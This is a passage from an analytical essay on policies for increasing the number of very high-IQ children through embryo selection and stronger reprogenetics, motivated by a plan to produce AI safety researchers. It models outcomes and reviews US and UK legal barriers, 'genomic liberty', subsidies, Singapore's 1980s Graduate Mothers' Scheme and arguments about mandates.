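| Policy | Births using the technique | Average gain | Children above +4 SDs | Children above +7 SDs |
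|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | none | none | 114 a year | 1 in 217,000 years |
| Voluntary, weak technique | 18,000 | 0.5 SD | 4 a year | 1 in 1.4 million years |
| Targeted, weak technique | 18,000 | 0.5 SD | 190 a year | 1 in 960 years |
| Universal mandate, weak technique | 3.6 million | 0.5 SD | 840 a year | 1 in 7,000 years |
| Voluntary, strong technique | 18,000 | 3 SDs | 2,900 a year | 1 in 2 years |
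| Targeted, strong technique | 18,000 | 3 SDs | 10,400 a year | 46 a year |
| Universal mandate, strong technique | 3.6 million | 3 SDs | 571,000 a year | 114 a year |

The number of very able people a policy produces is proportional to its uptake, so going from 0.5% of births to all births multiplies that number by 200. Increasing the gain per person can have a much greater effect, because the normal curve drops by a larger factor with each additional SD above the mean. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 3 SDs multiplies the number of people above +4 SDs by about 680, and the number above +7 SDs by nearly 800,000.

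Under any policy, the weak technique would produce almost no one at 7 SDs, the level Benson-Tilsen hopes for. Even if a government forced every couple in the country to use IVF, raising IVF births to 36 times today's number, it could expect one such person in about 7,000 years. A stronger technique would achieve more without forcing anyone. A gain of about 2.3 SDs among 18,000 volunteers' children would produce as many people above the 4 SD threshold as the weak technique would under a universal mandate.

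Even a gain of 3 SDs would produce too few people for the plan if few parents used the technique. One person above 7 SDs every two years is about 11 in two decades, not the large group Benson-Tilsen has in mind. Raising voluntary use from 0.5% to 10% of births would multiply that number by 20, while adding one more SD to the gain would multiply it by about 43. So uptake matters once the technique is strong, but improving the technique further could matter more.

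### Why a weak technique makes targeting attractive

With the weak technique, targeting raises the number of children above 4 SDs from 4 to 190, a factor of 46. With the strong technique, it raises the number from 2,900 to 10,400, a factor of less than 4. When selection adds little, most of the result comes from the choice of parents, so planners have a strong incentive to care who the parents are. That incentive weakens as the technique improves, because ordinary couples' children can then reach the threshold too.

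The temptation to use the targeted scheme would fade more slowly for someone who insisted on 7 SDs. Even with a gain of 3 SDs, the targeted scheme would produce about eighty times as many people at that level as the untargeted one, because most children would still fall far short. The temptation depends on how far the technique leaves an ordinary couple's child from the goal, so a more ambitious goal brings it back.

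These figures probably overstate the benefit of targeting. They assume that the recruited couples' children would vary as much as children in the whole country, but they would vary less. If about half the variation in IQ lies between families, as the 10.6-point spread among siblings implies, planners could reach an average of +1.2 SDs by drawing couples at random from roughly the top ninth. The weak technique would then produce about 36 children a year above 4 SDs instead of 190, and 5 of those would have passed that mark anyway. That is still almost nine times the untargeted result.

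### How a technique could reach 3 SDs

Adding more embryos won't be enough on its own. Gwern thought that hundreds of embryos from lab-grown eggs might yield 1 to 2 SDs, in line with the first table. Each additional embryo costs money to make and test, and is less likely than the last to beat the best so far.

Repeated selection avoids this problem because every round mixes the genes of the chosen embryos and creates new variation to select from. At about 7 points a round, gaining 45 points would take seven rounds, or fewer if each round used more embryos. Gwern expected that a dozen rounds could add many standard deviations, perhaps within a year of laboratory work. But the first such embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million. They might also resemble the original donors very little, so parents who want a child of their own may not want one of these embryos.

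Benson-Tilsen argues in *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025) that the main obstacle is epigenomic correction, not the quality of polygenic scores. Cells carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and a cell that has been edited or grown in a laboratory must have the right marks before it can develop into a healthy baby. Benson-Tilsen thinks solving this would take much less than a Manhattan Project. If so, money spent on cell biology would do more for the AI-risk plan than money spent persuading parents to buy what is on sale now. Research on scores still has some value because a more accurate score increases the gain from every round of selection.

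### Where the numbers could be wrong

The gain of 0.5 SD assumes ten usable embryos, but Gwern puts the usual number at around five. With five, the gain falls to about 0.36 SD, and the universal mandate would produce about 490 people a year above 4 SDs instead of 840. The highest-scoring embryos may also fail to survive freezing or to implant. When Gwern modeled these losses for two groups of real IVF patients, the gain with the 2016 score shrank from about 3 points to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. The same proportional loss would cut today's gain of 7 points to between about 1 and 1.6. At a gain of 0.1 SD, the mandate would produce about 170 people a year, not many more than the 114 who would exist anyway. Fertile couples would probably do better than those patients, but nobody has tested this.

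Assuming an unchanged spread also favors the mandate. Choosing the top scorer in every family would make the chosen children slightly more alike, and that alone would reduce 840 to roughly 550. Nucleus tested its model on people of European ancestry, and such scores usually work less well for everyone else. A policy covering all American births would therefore produce a smaller average gain for some families, which would reduce the number further.

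The far end of the curve is the least certain part. If the true SD of IQ were only 5% larger than the normal curve assumes, the number of people above 4 SDs would more than double and the number above 7 SDs would rise tenfold. This is hard to check, because test makers set their scales by testing a few thousand people, and a group that size probably won't include anyone above 4 SDs.

Polygenic scores might also fail at the extremes of a trait. *Sibling similarity can reveal key insights into genetic architecture* describes how to infer the cause of an extreme trait from a person's siblings. If thousands of variants with small effects produced it, the siblings should also be above average, though less so. If a new mutation produced it, the siblings should look ordinary. If a rare inherited variant with a large effect produced it, some siblings should be just as extreme and others ordinary.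 Scores based on common variants can capture only the first pattern. Relying on them also means assuming that effects keep adding up, but a combination of variants far outside the range of living people might bring no further benefit, or might do harm.

Passing the 4 SD threshold would not by itself make anyone an alignment researcher, because an IQ test consists of short problems with known answers. If one in a hundred of those who passed had the other qualities needed and wanted to do the work, voluntary use of the strong technique would produce about 29 such researchers a year, compared with one every 24 years from voluntary use of the weak one.

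## Lifting barriers and leaving the choice to parents

American parents can already buy embryo selection for IQ, so lifting barriers would change little for them today. The AI-risk plan depends on strong reprogenetics, and most of the barriers to it restrict researchers.

### Barriers in late 2026

| Barrier | What it stops | Effect on today's selection | Effect on strong reprogenetics |
|---|---|---|---|
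| US ban on trials of edited embryos | Pregnancies from edited embryos | None | Closes the editing route to parents |
| US limits on federal research money | Federally funded work that creates or destroys human embryos | Very little | Slows the basic science |
| Biobank conditions | Building IQ predictors from some large collections of DNA | Keeps scores less accurate | Makes each round of selection or editing less effective |
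| British law on embryo testing | Choosing an embryo by its polygenic score | Complete ban | Bans methods that rely on such scores |
| Professional bodies' advice | Nothing by law | Discourages some clinics | Little so far |

The American ban on edited babies works through the budget. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and this rule covers edited embryos meant for pregnancy. Section 734 of *119th Congress Public Law 37*, the spending law for fiscal 2026, forbids the FDA to spend money acknowledging applications for research on embryos with heritable modifications. The law treats any such application as never received, so the trial cannot begin, however good the evidence is.

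Laboratory research on embryos that won't be implanted remains legal, and so does embryo selection, which doesn't change DNA. The wording is less clear about a child conceived from lab-grown eggs with no deliberate DNA edits.

The ban is part of a yearly spending law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the government is now running on a stopgap that expires on December 11, 2026. A draft stopgap from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) kept the previous year's conditions, so the ban is almost certainly still in force. It will probably continue, since the House bill for fiscal 2027 repeats it under the same section number, according to Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

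Some members of Congress tried to drop the ban in 2019. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that Sanford Bishop, who chaired the House panel in charge of the bill, left it out of the first draft. Representative Nita Lowey objected that the rule was a "blanket denial" that ignored the merits of each case. But both accepted an amendment that put it back. Bishop had come to see the ban as a safeguard until the responsible committees wrote a proper policy, and seven years later it is still in place.

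Deleting Section 734 would let the FDA review applications involving edited embryos and reject those without good evidence of safety, which today would be all of them. The ban probably matters more for investment, because a company has little reason to spend ten years developing a product that the FDA is barred from reviewing.

A second budget rule, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, bars the use of federal health money for research that creates human embryos for study or destroys them. ERLC's *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), a guide from a Southern Baptist policy group that supports the amendment, identifies it as Section 508 of the health spending bill. The fiscal 2026 version of that bill is now law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*.

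In early 2026, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) added an obstacle by pausing new submissions to its registry of embryonic stem cell lines (Seger 2026, *Recent NIH Policy Actions of Interest*). Scientists with federal grants may use only lines on that registry, and embryonic stem cells are one possible starting point for lab-grown eggs. Neither the pause nor the registry requirement restricts privately funded research.

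### Britain and the other countries that restrict selection

Britain bans the embryo selection that American companies sell, which uses polygenic scores and is known as PGT-P. Thompson, who heads the country's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), points out in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* that British law forbids every embryo test except those for a short list of purposes. The health minister Merron (2025), in *Genetics*, told Parliament that testing for disease requires a significant risk of a serious disability or illness. A family that carries the gene for cystic fibrosis can meet this requirement, but a couple with an ordinary risk of diabetes cannot, and a score for IQ has nothing to do with illness.

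Some couples try to get around the law by having American companies score their embryos' data, according to *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*, published by PET, a British fertility and genetics charity. Thompson replies that a British clinic would break the law by acting on the results, and that patients have no automatic right to an embryo's raw genetic data. The National Health Service's Genomics Education Programme says that a clinic offering the scores itself could lose its license and might face criminal charges.

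Most countries with a large IVF industry have similar restrictions, though few have ruled specifically on polygenic scores. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) compares ten of these countries. Only the United States clearly allows embryos to be selected by polygenic score. Britain has declared it unlawful, Russia might allow it to screen for disease, and the other seven, including China, Japan, Germany and France, probably do not allow it.

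According to Ishii's figures for 2019, the United States carried out about 7% of the ten countries' IVF cycles and China 45%. If all ten adopted American rules, selection would be legal in about fourteen times as many cycles. That would be a large change for parents and the companies, but it would do little for the AI-risk plan, which needs a stronger technique.

National rules can change. Germany and Italy once banned all genetic testing of embryos, then allowed it for serious genetic disease after court rulings or long public debate. Thompson writes that parts of the British law are outdated, but leaves it to Parliament to decide whether to change the rules on polygenic scores.

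Professional advice is the weakest barrier, because American clinics can ignore it without penalty, and the companies' sales show that some do. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) rejects using the scores to choose traits like intelligence because "trait selection is not within the scope of reproductive medicine". The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) has endorsed a statement by European geneticists that clinical use of the scores is "unproven and unethical".

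### Genomic liberty

Benson-Tilsen wants parents' freedom to be protected by more than an absence of laws. *The principle of genomic liberty* proposes that parents have a right to choose their children's genomes, and that the state may interfere only for a few exceptional reasons. The proposal is modeled on freedom of speech. In 1977 two Jewish lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union helped defend neo-Nazis' right to demonstrate. Similarly, someone could think it wrong for deaf parents to choose a deaf child and still defend their legal right to do so.

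This is a negative right, meaning a right to be left alone, so a couple who cannot afford the technique have no claim to it. Benson-Tilsen treats a right of access as a separate idea in the same spirit. The principle does not protect any particular method, so a state could ban an unsafe way of editing. It also covers only human DNA, not genes from other species or variants that no human has. Within those limits it is very broad, and would allow a single parent to have a clone, for example.

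A state could restrict six kinds of choice without violating the principle:

- Choices that are clearly very unsafe, such as traits far outside the human range or many untested changes at once.
- Choices that remove a core part of human nature, such as love, conscience or curiosity.
- Choices that would do extreme harm to other people. Benson-Tilsen's example is a child with one-in-a-billion disagreeableness and one-in-600 lack of conscientiousness, who would stand a high chance of extreme psychopathy.
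- Use of someone's DNA without consent, for instance to clone a stranger.
- Choices by parents whose mental disability is so severe that they cannot judge what they are choosing. Benson-Tilsen would prefer to let their caretakers decide.
- Choices that would leave the child permanently unable to communicate thoughts and feelings.

Benson-Tilsen expects parents to make some mistakes and their children to say so when they grow up, which would warn later parents and, if necessary, lawmakers. The last exception protects this warning, which is the scheme's main safeguard, because a child who could never describe suffering could not give it.

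Five narrower liberties get stronger protection, much as the First Amendment names speech, religion and assembly instead of protecting free thought in general. These include letting parents pass on their own traits, so that the law cannot make deaf or autistic people disappear against their will. Parents may also move a child closer to the average. For example, a couple who expect a child with an IQ of about 85 could aim for 95. Benson-Tilsen thinks it would be perverse to forbid this as "enhancement" when it reduces inequality. Another liberty lets parents make well-informed choices for the child's own wellbeing, including higher intelligence and a longer life.

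The other two matter most for AI risk. One is the liberty not to intervene, under which no law could force parents to use the technology or to change any particular trait. Benson-Tilsen presents it as part of a political bargain in which people who find genetic engineering abhorrent may tolerate other people's use of it if they know nobody will ever force it on them. Benson-Tilsen hesitates over one case, a condition that would leave a child suffering and forever unable to say so, but leans toward allowing no exception even there.

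The other is the liberty to choose for the benefit of others. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a choice that makes a child more likely to contribute to important scientific advances. A couple who selected for intelligence in the hope that their child would help make AI safe would fit this example.

Genomic liberty protects parents much less against pressure from other people than against the state. If many parents choose very tall sons, everyone may end up less healthy and no better off, but the state still may not forbid the choice. Neighbors may disapprove, and professional bodies may impose waiting periods or insist that parents hear certain facts. The right belongs only to parents, so a government could not invoke it to produce gifted children itself. Benson-Tilsen sees no conflict between genomic liberty and an international ban on state programs to create "supersoldiers".

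Benson-Tilsen admits to knowing almost nothing about law and expects to revise the proposal. Its exception for unsafe choices may cover the very people the AI-risk plan calls for. A child whose intelligence was 7 SDs above average would probably be outside the known human range. Benson-Tilsen's own example of an unsafe trait, a man ten feet tall, is much more extreme, at around 17 SDs, but nobody could show in advance that 7 SDs of intelligence was safe.

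Benson-Tilsen discusses a similar case, a superhumanly low risk of cancer, and concludes that it might deserve protection once there is good reason to think it safe. For intelligence, that evidence would have to come from children born at 4 SDs, then 5, then 6, and each group would take decades to grow up. A state could ban the final step in the meantime without violating genomic liberty.

### Opening data and paying for research

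A government can help develop the technology without influencing anyone's decisions about children. The cheapest way is to open data it already holds. Biobanks store DNA from many volunteers, and some also store cognitive test results. At least one large government collection does not let researchers use its data to build an IQ predictor. Supporters of embryo editing think this data would nearly double the effect of a given number of edits.

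The average gain from embryo selection grows with the square root of the share of sibling differences that a score explains. Doubling Nucleus's 19% to 38% would raise the gain with ten embryos from about 7 IQ points to 10, and repeated selection would need five rounds instead of seven to add 45 points. That would be useful, but it would not make the present technique strong.

Many volunteers gave their DNA to help cure diseases, and some would be dismayed to learn that companies were using it to rank embryos by intelligence. If they withdrew, medical research would suffer too. This is a serious reason not to change the rules for existing collections without asking the volunteers, but it does not apply to a new collection whose volunteers agree to this use from the start.

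Research money could do more, because the missing techniques are mostly matters of cell biology. Benson-Tilsen's list of useful fields includes the chemical marks that control genes in eggs and sperm, methods of moving and sorting chromosomes, and tiny devices for handling single cells. Much of this work can begin in cultured cells and animals, and the Dickey-Wicker Amendment allows the federal government to fund such research. The amendment would block that funding once scientists had to create human embryos to test a method. The research could also help infertile couples and people with inherited diseases, so a legislature could support it without accepting any claim about AI.

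Private donors have begun to fund some of it. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, opened a special round called Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment and planned to give away $2 million to $4 million. Benson-Tilsen is one of the recommenders who evaluate the applications, and their judgments and the funder's together determine the grants. Benson-Tilsen has told applicants that projects are of little interest if their best plausible result is a small gain in brainpower, and that reprogenetics looks like the approach most likely to work.

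The whole round would cover only 0.2% to 2% of the cost of developing strong reprogenetics, which an estimate mentioned earlier put at $200 million to $1 billion. One gene-editing entrepreneur has complained that a promising project to turn stem cells into embryos was stuck for lack of $4 million for primate tests. Even a modest public program could be many times larger than the round.

### The case for keeping the barriers

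Most of the medical bodies' objections concern the polygenic embryo tests now on sale. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics concludes in *Polygenic Risk Score Testing Embryo Selection* that the practice has moved too fast on too little evidence. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology accepts that polygenic scores can identify groups of people at higher risk, but considers predictions for individuals highly unreliable. That gives a couple with five embryos good reason to distrust a ranking of them, but it is less relevant to a plan judged by its results across thousands of families.

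The British regulator's advisers add that screening may reduce a couple's chance of having a baby, because the couple may reject embryos that would have grown into healthy children. This is a strong objection to discarding embryos with low scores. It is much weaker if the couple use the scores only to choose which embryo to implant first, and freeze the rest.

PET's *PGT-P in the UK the public needs more from the HFEA* replies to Thompson that the scores have improved considerably since Parliament wrote the present rules, and that good counseling can keep patients from expecting too much. It also cites the test that counts an embryo's chromosomes, which the regulator's advisers were wary of at first but by 2023 had given their best rating for reducing miscarriage in most patients. The comparison is only partly fair, because researchers could check chromosome testing within months by seeing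 whether pregnancies continued, while checking a score for adult IQ takes about twenty years.

Ishii raises a different worry, that genes which help with one trait may do harm elsewhere. A 2022 study found a causal link between higher IQ and a greater risk of Parkinson's disease, so widespread selection for intelligence could lead to more cases. The effect should be small with today's technique, but it would grow with larger changes. Parents could also look at a score for Parkinson's.

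Suppose, for example, that a disease affects 2% of people, and each SD of added intelligence raises the underlying risk by a tenth of an SD. A gain of half an SD would then raise the share affected to about 2.3%, and a gain of 3 SDs to about 4%. Nobody knows the true figures for most diseases, and a technique strong enough for the AI-risk plan would magnify every side effect that researchers had missed. This seems to me the best of the scientific objections, and it applies more to strong reprogenetics than to anything parents can buy now.

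Ishii also fears for the children's upbringing. Parents who trust a predicted score may forget that a clever child still needs teaching and encouragement. If the child falls short, they may be disappointed, or push so hard that the child comes to resent them. In an American survey that Ishii cites, false expectations were the most common worry about this kind of selection. Nobody has yet studied families with selected children, and the opposite is just as plausible, since people who pay thousands of dollars for a few IQ points will probably not neglect their child's schooling.

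Ishii concludes that governments should warn the public now and consider a ban, perhaps with a later exception for serious adult-onset diseases that would still leave selection for IQ illegal. Benson-Tilsen prefers to leave most harms to social norms and professional rules until there is a strong reason for a law. The evidence on today's selection supports a policy between these two. Exaggerated claims call for strict advertising rules, and uncertainty about effects on the children calls for long-term studies, but neither requires a ban on a choice whose likely effects are small. Strong techniques would first need to be proven safe, a requirement that genomic liberty allows.

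### What parents would do with the freedom

Allowing parents to select embryos for intelligence does not mean they will. About half of the Americans in the surveys Ishii cites accept such selection, but those who accept it would not necessarily pay for it. More of them approve of selection against disease, and parents who want both intelligence and health have to compromise, because the embryo with the highest predicted IQ is seldom the healthiest.

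If parents give equal weight to two unrelated traits, such as health and intelligence, the gain in each falls to about 71% (1/√2) of the gain from selecting for that trait alone. A technique that could add 3 SDs of intelligence would add 2.1. Among the 18,000 voluntary births in the earlier example, the number of children above 4 SDs would drop from 2,900 a year to about 540, and a person above 7 SDs would appear about once a century instead of once every two years. The loss would be smaller if health and intelligence tend to go together, and larger if parents also cared about height or temperament.

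Allowing parents to enhance their children also does not ensure that the children will work on AI safety. A gifted child may prefer music or finance, or take a job at an AI company, and a government committed to parental choice has no way to prevent it.

Supporters reply that nobody needs to steer either decision. Many parents want bright children for ordinary reasons, and if enough of them use a strong technique, some of the children will become interested in AI on their own. Supporters also expect people who worry about AI to be overrepresented among the first users, even if no one recruits them, and their children would at least grow up hearing about the problem.

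This reply is reasonable if the technique is strong and cheap enough for many families to use. It fails for the embryo selection now on sale, and a free market may not lead to a stronger technique. Benson-Tilsen considers epigenomic correction the main obstacle to strong reprogenetics, but companies that score ordinary IVF embryos don't need it, so they have little reason to pay for the research.

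## Subsidies, targeted incentives and mandates

Lifting barriers does not lower the price of embryo selection. IVF and IQ scores for the embryos together cost an American couple more than $20,000, and Live Science (2026) notes that Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, does not cover IVF. A government that wanted more parents to select embryos could cover the cost for everyone, reward the couples or choices it preferred, or require selection by law.

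### Paying for everyone

Dominic Cummings, who later became chief adviser to the British prime minister Boris Johnson, called in 2014 for public funding of egg selection. He wrote on his blog that he saw no obvious reason why rich people would not choose the egg with the highest predicted IQ. The Week's *Dominic Cummings called for 'designer babies' on NHS* quotes his proposed remedy, that "a national health system should fund everybody to do this".

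Two bioethicists, Sheetal Soni and Julian Savulescu, similarly argue in The Hastings Center's *Polygenic Embryo Screening* that people have a right to basic reproductive selection, just as they have a right to basic health care, and that regulators should make sure the benefits do not depend on ability to pay. A supporter of embryo selection on LessWrong compares it to public schooling, which society pays for because it has a strong interest in a healthy and productive next generation. The writer argues that the same reasoning will apply to embryo selection once it is cheap enough for what it achieves, and mainly hopes the technology will produce people able to guide humanity through the arrival of AI.

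Cummings, Soni and Savulescu are mostly concerned with fairness. If only rich families can select, their children may gain a genetic advantage on top of the advantages they already have. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan, in an interview with Human Progress, replies that new medical technology usually starts out expensive and spreads once insurers see that it works. She compares it to computers, which only the rich could once afford and which now cost as little as $65. But IVF, first used successfully in 1978, is still expensive. A cycle costs as much as a used car because it takes expensive drugs, a minor operation and many hours of skilled work. Many American insurers cover it only because state law requires them to.

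Making screening free would not close the whole gap either. In the *Science* survey mentioned earlier, 48% of respondents with a college degree were willing to use free screening to help a child get into a top college, compared with 43% of all respondents, according to Prospect's *Imagine you could select your future child based on likely intelligence* (2023). Current scores also work best for people of European ancestry, so the same voucher would give some families a larger gain than others. Still, a gap of a few percentage points is much smaller than the gap between families who can afford $20,000 and those who cannot. The fairness argument holds despite these objections, but its importance depends on how much the technique can do. If the gain is 5 to 7 IQ points, a good school or a stable home probably matters more.

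The comparison with schools also relies on benefits to other people. A gifted child may grow up to make discoveries that help strangers, and the parents receive only a small part of that benefit. The parents may therefore spend less on selection than would be best for everyone, and economists usually recommend a subsidy in such cases.

On this second argument, a government would get more for its money by paying only for choices that benefit others. Strangers gain nothing, for example, when a couple choose a tall child. Fairness favors a voucher that parents can use as they like, but the AI-risk argument is entirely about benefit to others, so anyone who funds embryo selection on that ground will always have some reason to attach conditions.

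Subsidizing today's technique would also be a poor use of money for the AI-risk plan. IVF accounts for about 100,000 American births a year, so free screening at Nucleus's price would cost at least $600 million annually. If every couple accepted, about 23 children born each year would have an IQ of at least 160, compared with about 7 if only the 18,000 volunteers in the earlier example used it. One year of this program would cost about as much as the earlier estimate for the entire development of strong reprogenetics.

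A reader of Soni and Savulescu's essay raised a different objection, that any program guaranteeing access will look like government encouragement. The objection has some merit, because public money makes a practice seem normal, and in the same survey people were more willing to screen when told that 90% of others would. But public health services pay for contraception without telling anyone to have fewer children, and most people can tell the difference. A government can keep funding separate from encouragement by letting doctors and patients decide and by not publishing a target for how many couples should use the service.

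The school comparison is risky for supporters, however, because states do more than pay for schools. They also decide what every child must learn and punish parents who keep children at home without teaching them. If embryo selection were like schooling, the comparison would support mandates as well as subsidies.

### Singapore's Graduate Mothers' Scheme

Singapore tried a targeted incentive in the 1980s, before anyone could select embryos, by rewarding some women for having children and others for having no more. Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew gave the reasons in his National Day Rally speech on August 14, 1983, *Talent for the Future* (Lee, 1983). He cited the 1980 census, which found that women aged 35 to 39 with no education had 3.5 children on average, while women with degrees had 1.65. He believed, from research on identical twins raised apart, that about 80% of a person's performance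 is inherited. If the pattern continued, he said, competence would decline, the economy would falter, and the administration would suffer.

Singapore produced about 2,000 graduates a year, and Lee expected to lose about 400 of them because graduates were not replacing themselves. Recruitment from abroad brought in fewer than 80. Lee also argued that the problem was urgent because a coming society of "computers and robotics" would need more educated workers.

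The calculation treated a degree as a measure of inherited ability, which the rest of the speech gives good reason to doubt. Lee told his audience that most girls had no education before 1960, and that many of the ablest students of the 1960s and 1970s had parents who never went to school. The women in his figures had been children in the 1940s and 1950s. Many must have missed school because of poverty or custom, so their lack of a certificate was weak evidence about their genes. Lee answered, with only the census as evidence, that universal schooling had since sorted people by ability, and that so many bright children from uneducated homes would probably not appear again.

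Singapore introduced the measures in 1984. *The Birth of AWARE* (Lyons, 2010) describes the most notorious, the Graduate Mothers Priority Scheme, which gave the children of university-educated women with three or more children priority in registering for primary school. Until then the government had given such priority to children whose parents were sterilized after their first or second child. Graduate mothers also received tax breaks, according to openDemocracy's *Regulating sexual citizenship in Singapore*. The government offered poor mothers with little education S$10,000 if they were under 30 and agreed to be sterilized after their first or second child. A new agency, the Social Development Unit, arranged outings and dances for single graduates to meet.

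The public reacted fiercely, in what newspapers called the Great Marriage Debate. Lyons writes that young men and women felt enormous pressure to marry early and have more children. According to *Uplifting Fertility of Better-Educated Women* (2017), a chapter by the demographer Saw Swee-Hock, people argued mainly about whether a mother's education determines her child's intelligence, and whether nature matters more than nurture. Many of the graduate women the policy favored also resented it. Some women founded AWARE, now Singapore's best-known feminist organization, in 1985.

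In the December 1984 general election, the governing party's share of the vote fell from 78% to 65%, though it won 77 of the 79 seats. Voters had other grievances, including a proposal to make them wait longer for their retirement savings, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the scheme. In 1985 the government withdrew the school priority for graduates' children.

The Los Angeles Times' *Singapore Tries to Help Its Educated Women Trade Spinsterhood for Motherhood* (1986) reports that Lee still defended the policy at a rally that year, comparing human inheritance to the breeding of fruit trees and race horses. He said it was working and cited a rise in the share of male graduates marrying graduates, from 37% in 1983 to 49%. But women had meanwhile come to outnumber men at the national university, so male graduates had more graduate women to marry, and the share would probably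 have risen anyway. The matchmaking unit's deputy director said that 250 of its participants had married.

In 1987 the government turned to a general campaign with the slogan "Have three, or more if you can afford it". AWARE's *Population Position Paper 1988* records that the minister Goh Chok Tong presented it as a policy with no link to parents' education. The public had forced the government to give up the most visible privilege tied to education, but Wagner's (1990) *From "Stop at two!" to "Have three if you can afford it!"* shows that a less visible one remained in the tax code. All parents could deduct S$1,500 from their taxable income for a third child. A working mother who had passed at least three school-leaving exams could also deduct 20% of her earnings until the child was 12. If she earned S$40,000, she could deduct S$9,500 in total, more than six times what a mother without the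 exams could claim.

### Why an offer can be wrong without forcing anyone

Singapore's scheme encouraged graduates to have a third child but did not require it. A defender of targeted incentives can say that the scheme failed because it was insulting and based on crude science, and that a better-designed reward would be harmless because people could turn it down.

Benson-Tilsen rejects this defense in *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, using the example of a government that pays only light-skinned people to have children. Taxes aside, the policy forces nobody and prevents no births, but Benson-Tilsen calls it wrong, and almost everyone would agree. So the absence of force does not make a policy acceptable.

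A state that pays selected people to have children ranks people by how much it would like more of their kind, and it taxes everyone, including those it ranks low, to fund the payments. People can object to this ranking even when it uses a trait that matters to government. Intelligence is such a trait, unlike the skin color in the example, because it affects medicine, engineering and perhaps human survival. Singapore's scheme used a trait that matters for the economy, and people still objected to the ranking. States also reward ability with scholarships, and few people take offense, but scholarships pay students to study rather than to have children.

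Benson-Tilsen objects that such policies assume a single standard of good traits and apply it to everyone. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* instead holds that "there aren't Good and Bad traits that can be decided on by collective consensus". Benson-Tilsen does think some traits, such as health, kindness and intelligence, are better than others, but wants parents rather than the state to act on such judgments. This position rules out a reward for selecting high IQ, even if the reward is open to everyone and would help make AI safe.

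One reader in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion suggested a milder kind of steering. The reader feared that very intelligent people with ordinary human failings could be more dangerous than AI, and suggested that a philanthropic program might offer free cognitive enhancement to people who also accepted moral enhancement, such as greater empathy or less bias. People could refuse, so it would be a "soft requirement", though the reader admitted that someone would have to define moral improvement.

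The proposal addresses a real weakness in the AI-risk plan, since some enhanced people might speed up dangerous research. But nobody has a reliable test for moral character, and selecting for it as well would reduce the gain in intelligence. The condition would also apply only to people who needed the free program. A rich couple could pay to select for intelligence without selecting for empathy, and their children are at least as likely as others to run an AI company.

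### Three questions that separate subsidy from steering

Whether a program steers people depends on its terms more than on its name. Three questions bring the terms out:

- Who is eligible?
- Which choices does the program pay for?
- What do people lose if they refuse?

A plain subsidy is open to anyone who can use the technique, is paid regardless of what the parents choose, and leaves people who decline as they were. The table applies the questions to four cases.

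| Policy | Who is eligible | What it pays for | What refusers lose | What kind of policy it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free screening for all IVF patients | Every IVF patient | Information, whatever the parents do with it | Nothing | Subsidy |
| $10,000 grant for implanting the embryo with the highest IQ score | Every IVF patient | One choice | The grant | Steering |
| Free cognitive enhancement tied to moral enhancement | Everyone | One package | The free enhancement | Steering, mainly of people who cannot pay |
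| Public insurer that won't treat diseases parents could have screened out | Every insured family | Screening against disease | Treatment for their child | Pressure close to a mandate |

Free screening passes easily, but the details of the program could change that. A laboratory report that ranks the embryos by IQ on the first page and lists disease risks at the back would nudge parents toward one choice without paying them to make it. A program that covered only tests for disease would also steer parents a little, because somebody has to decide which conditions count as diseases. The right that Soni and Savulescu propose raises the same problem, because it covers selection that is important to health and well-being, and people disagree about what that includes. The safest design lets parents choose which scores to see.

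The IQ grant pays parents to put the state's preference above their own, even though it is open to everyone and takes nothing away from those who refuse. A couple with a family history of breast cancer might want the embryo with the lowest cancer risk, and the grant would in effect charge them $10,000 for acting on what they know about their own family.

Singapore's scheme fails on eligibility, because the mother's education decided whether the state paid her to have children or to stop. It also does worse on the third question than it seems to, because popular schools have a fixed number of places, and giving one child priority moves another down the list. Unlike a tax credit, a reward from a limited supply is always partly a penalty for everyone who does not get it. The S$10,000 sterilization payment meant far more to a poor family than to a rich one, and the procedure was often permanent,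 so a woman who accepted in a bad year could regret it for life.

The test's questions show only how far the state has begun to choose between people or between traits. A subsidy that passes may still be unwise, and a policy can fail without being as bad as Singapore's.

### Arguments for a legal duty

In *The Illiberality of 'Liberal Eugenics'* (2007), the legal scholar Dov Fox works out what the school comparison implies. Fox starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society must fairly distribute "social primary goods", the things anyone would want whatever their plans in life, such as income and opportunity. Fox adds "natural primary goods", inherited capacities that are useful in almost any life, such as resistance to disease and general cognitive ability.

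Liberal states let parents decide about religion and piano lessons, but they compel basic education and some medical care because a child needs these to become an independent adult. Fox argues that if a safe and effective genetic technique could supply capacities that were as broadly useful, the same principle would allow the state to compel its use too. Someone who accepts compulsory schooling but rejects compulsory enhancement needs to explain the difference. Fox does not want compulsory enhancement, and presents the argument as a problem for liberal theory, which seems to lead to a policy that liberals find appalling.

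Liberals have at least two good answers. First, schooling acts on a child who already exists and takes little from the parents beyond some control over the child's day, whereas compulsory embryo selection would require a woman to take hormones and have surgery to remove her eggs. Liberal states have strong reasons not to force medical procedures on competent adults. Second, school laws require only a basic education. A matching genetic duty would be to avoid severe impairment, which would not produce the people of extraordinary ability that the plan needs.

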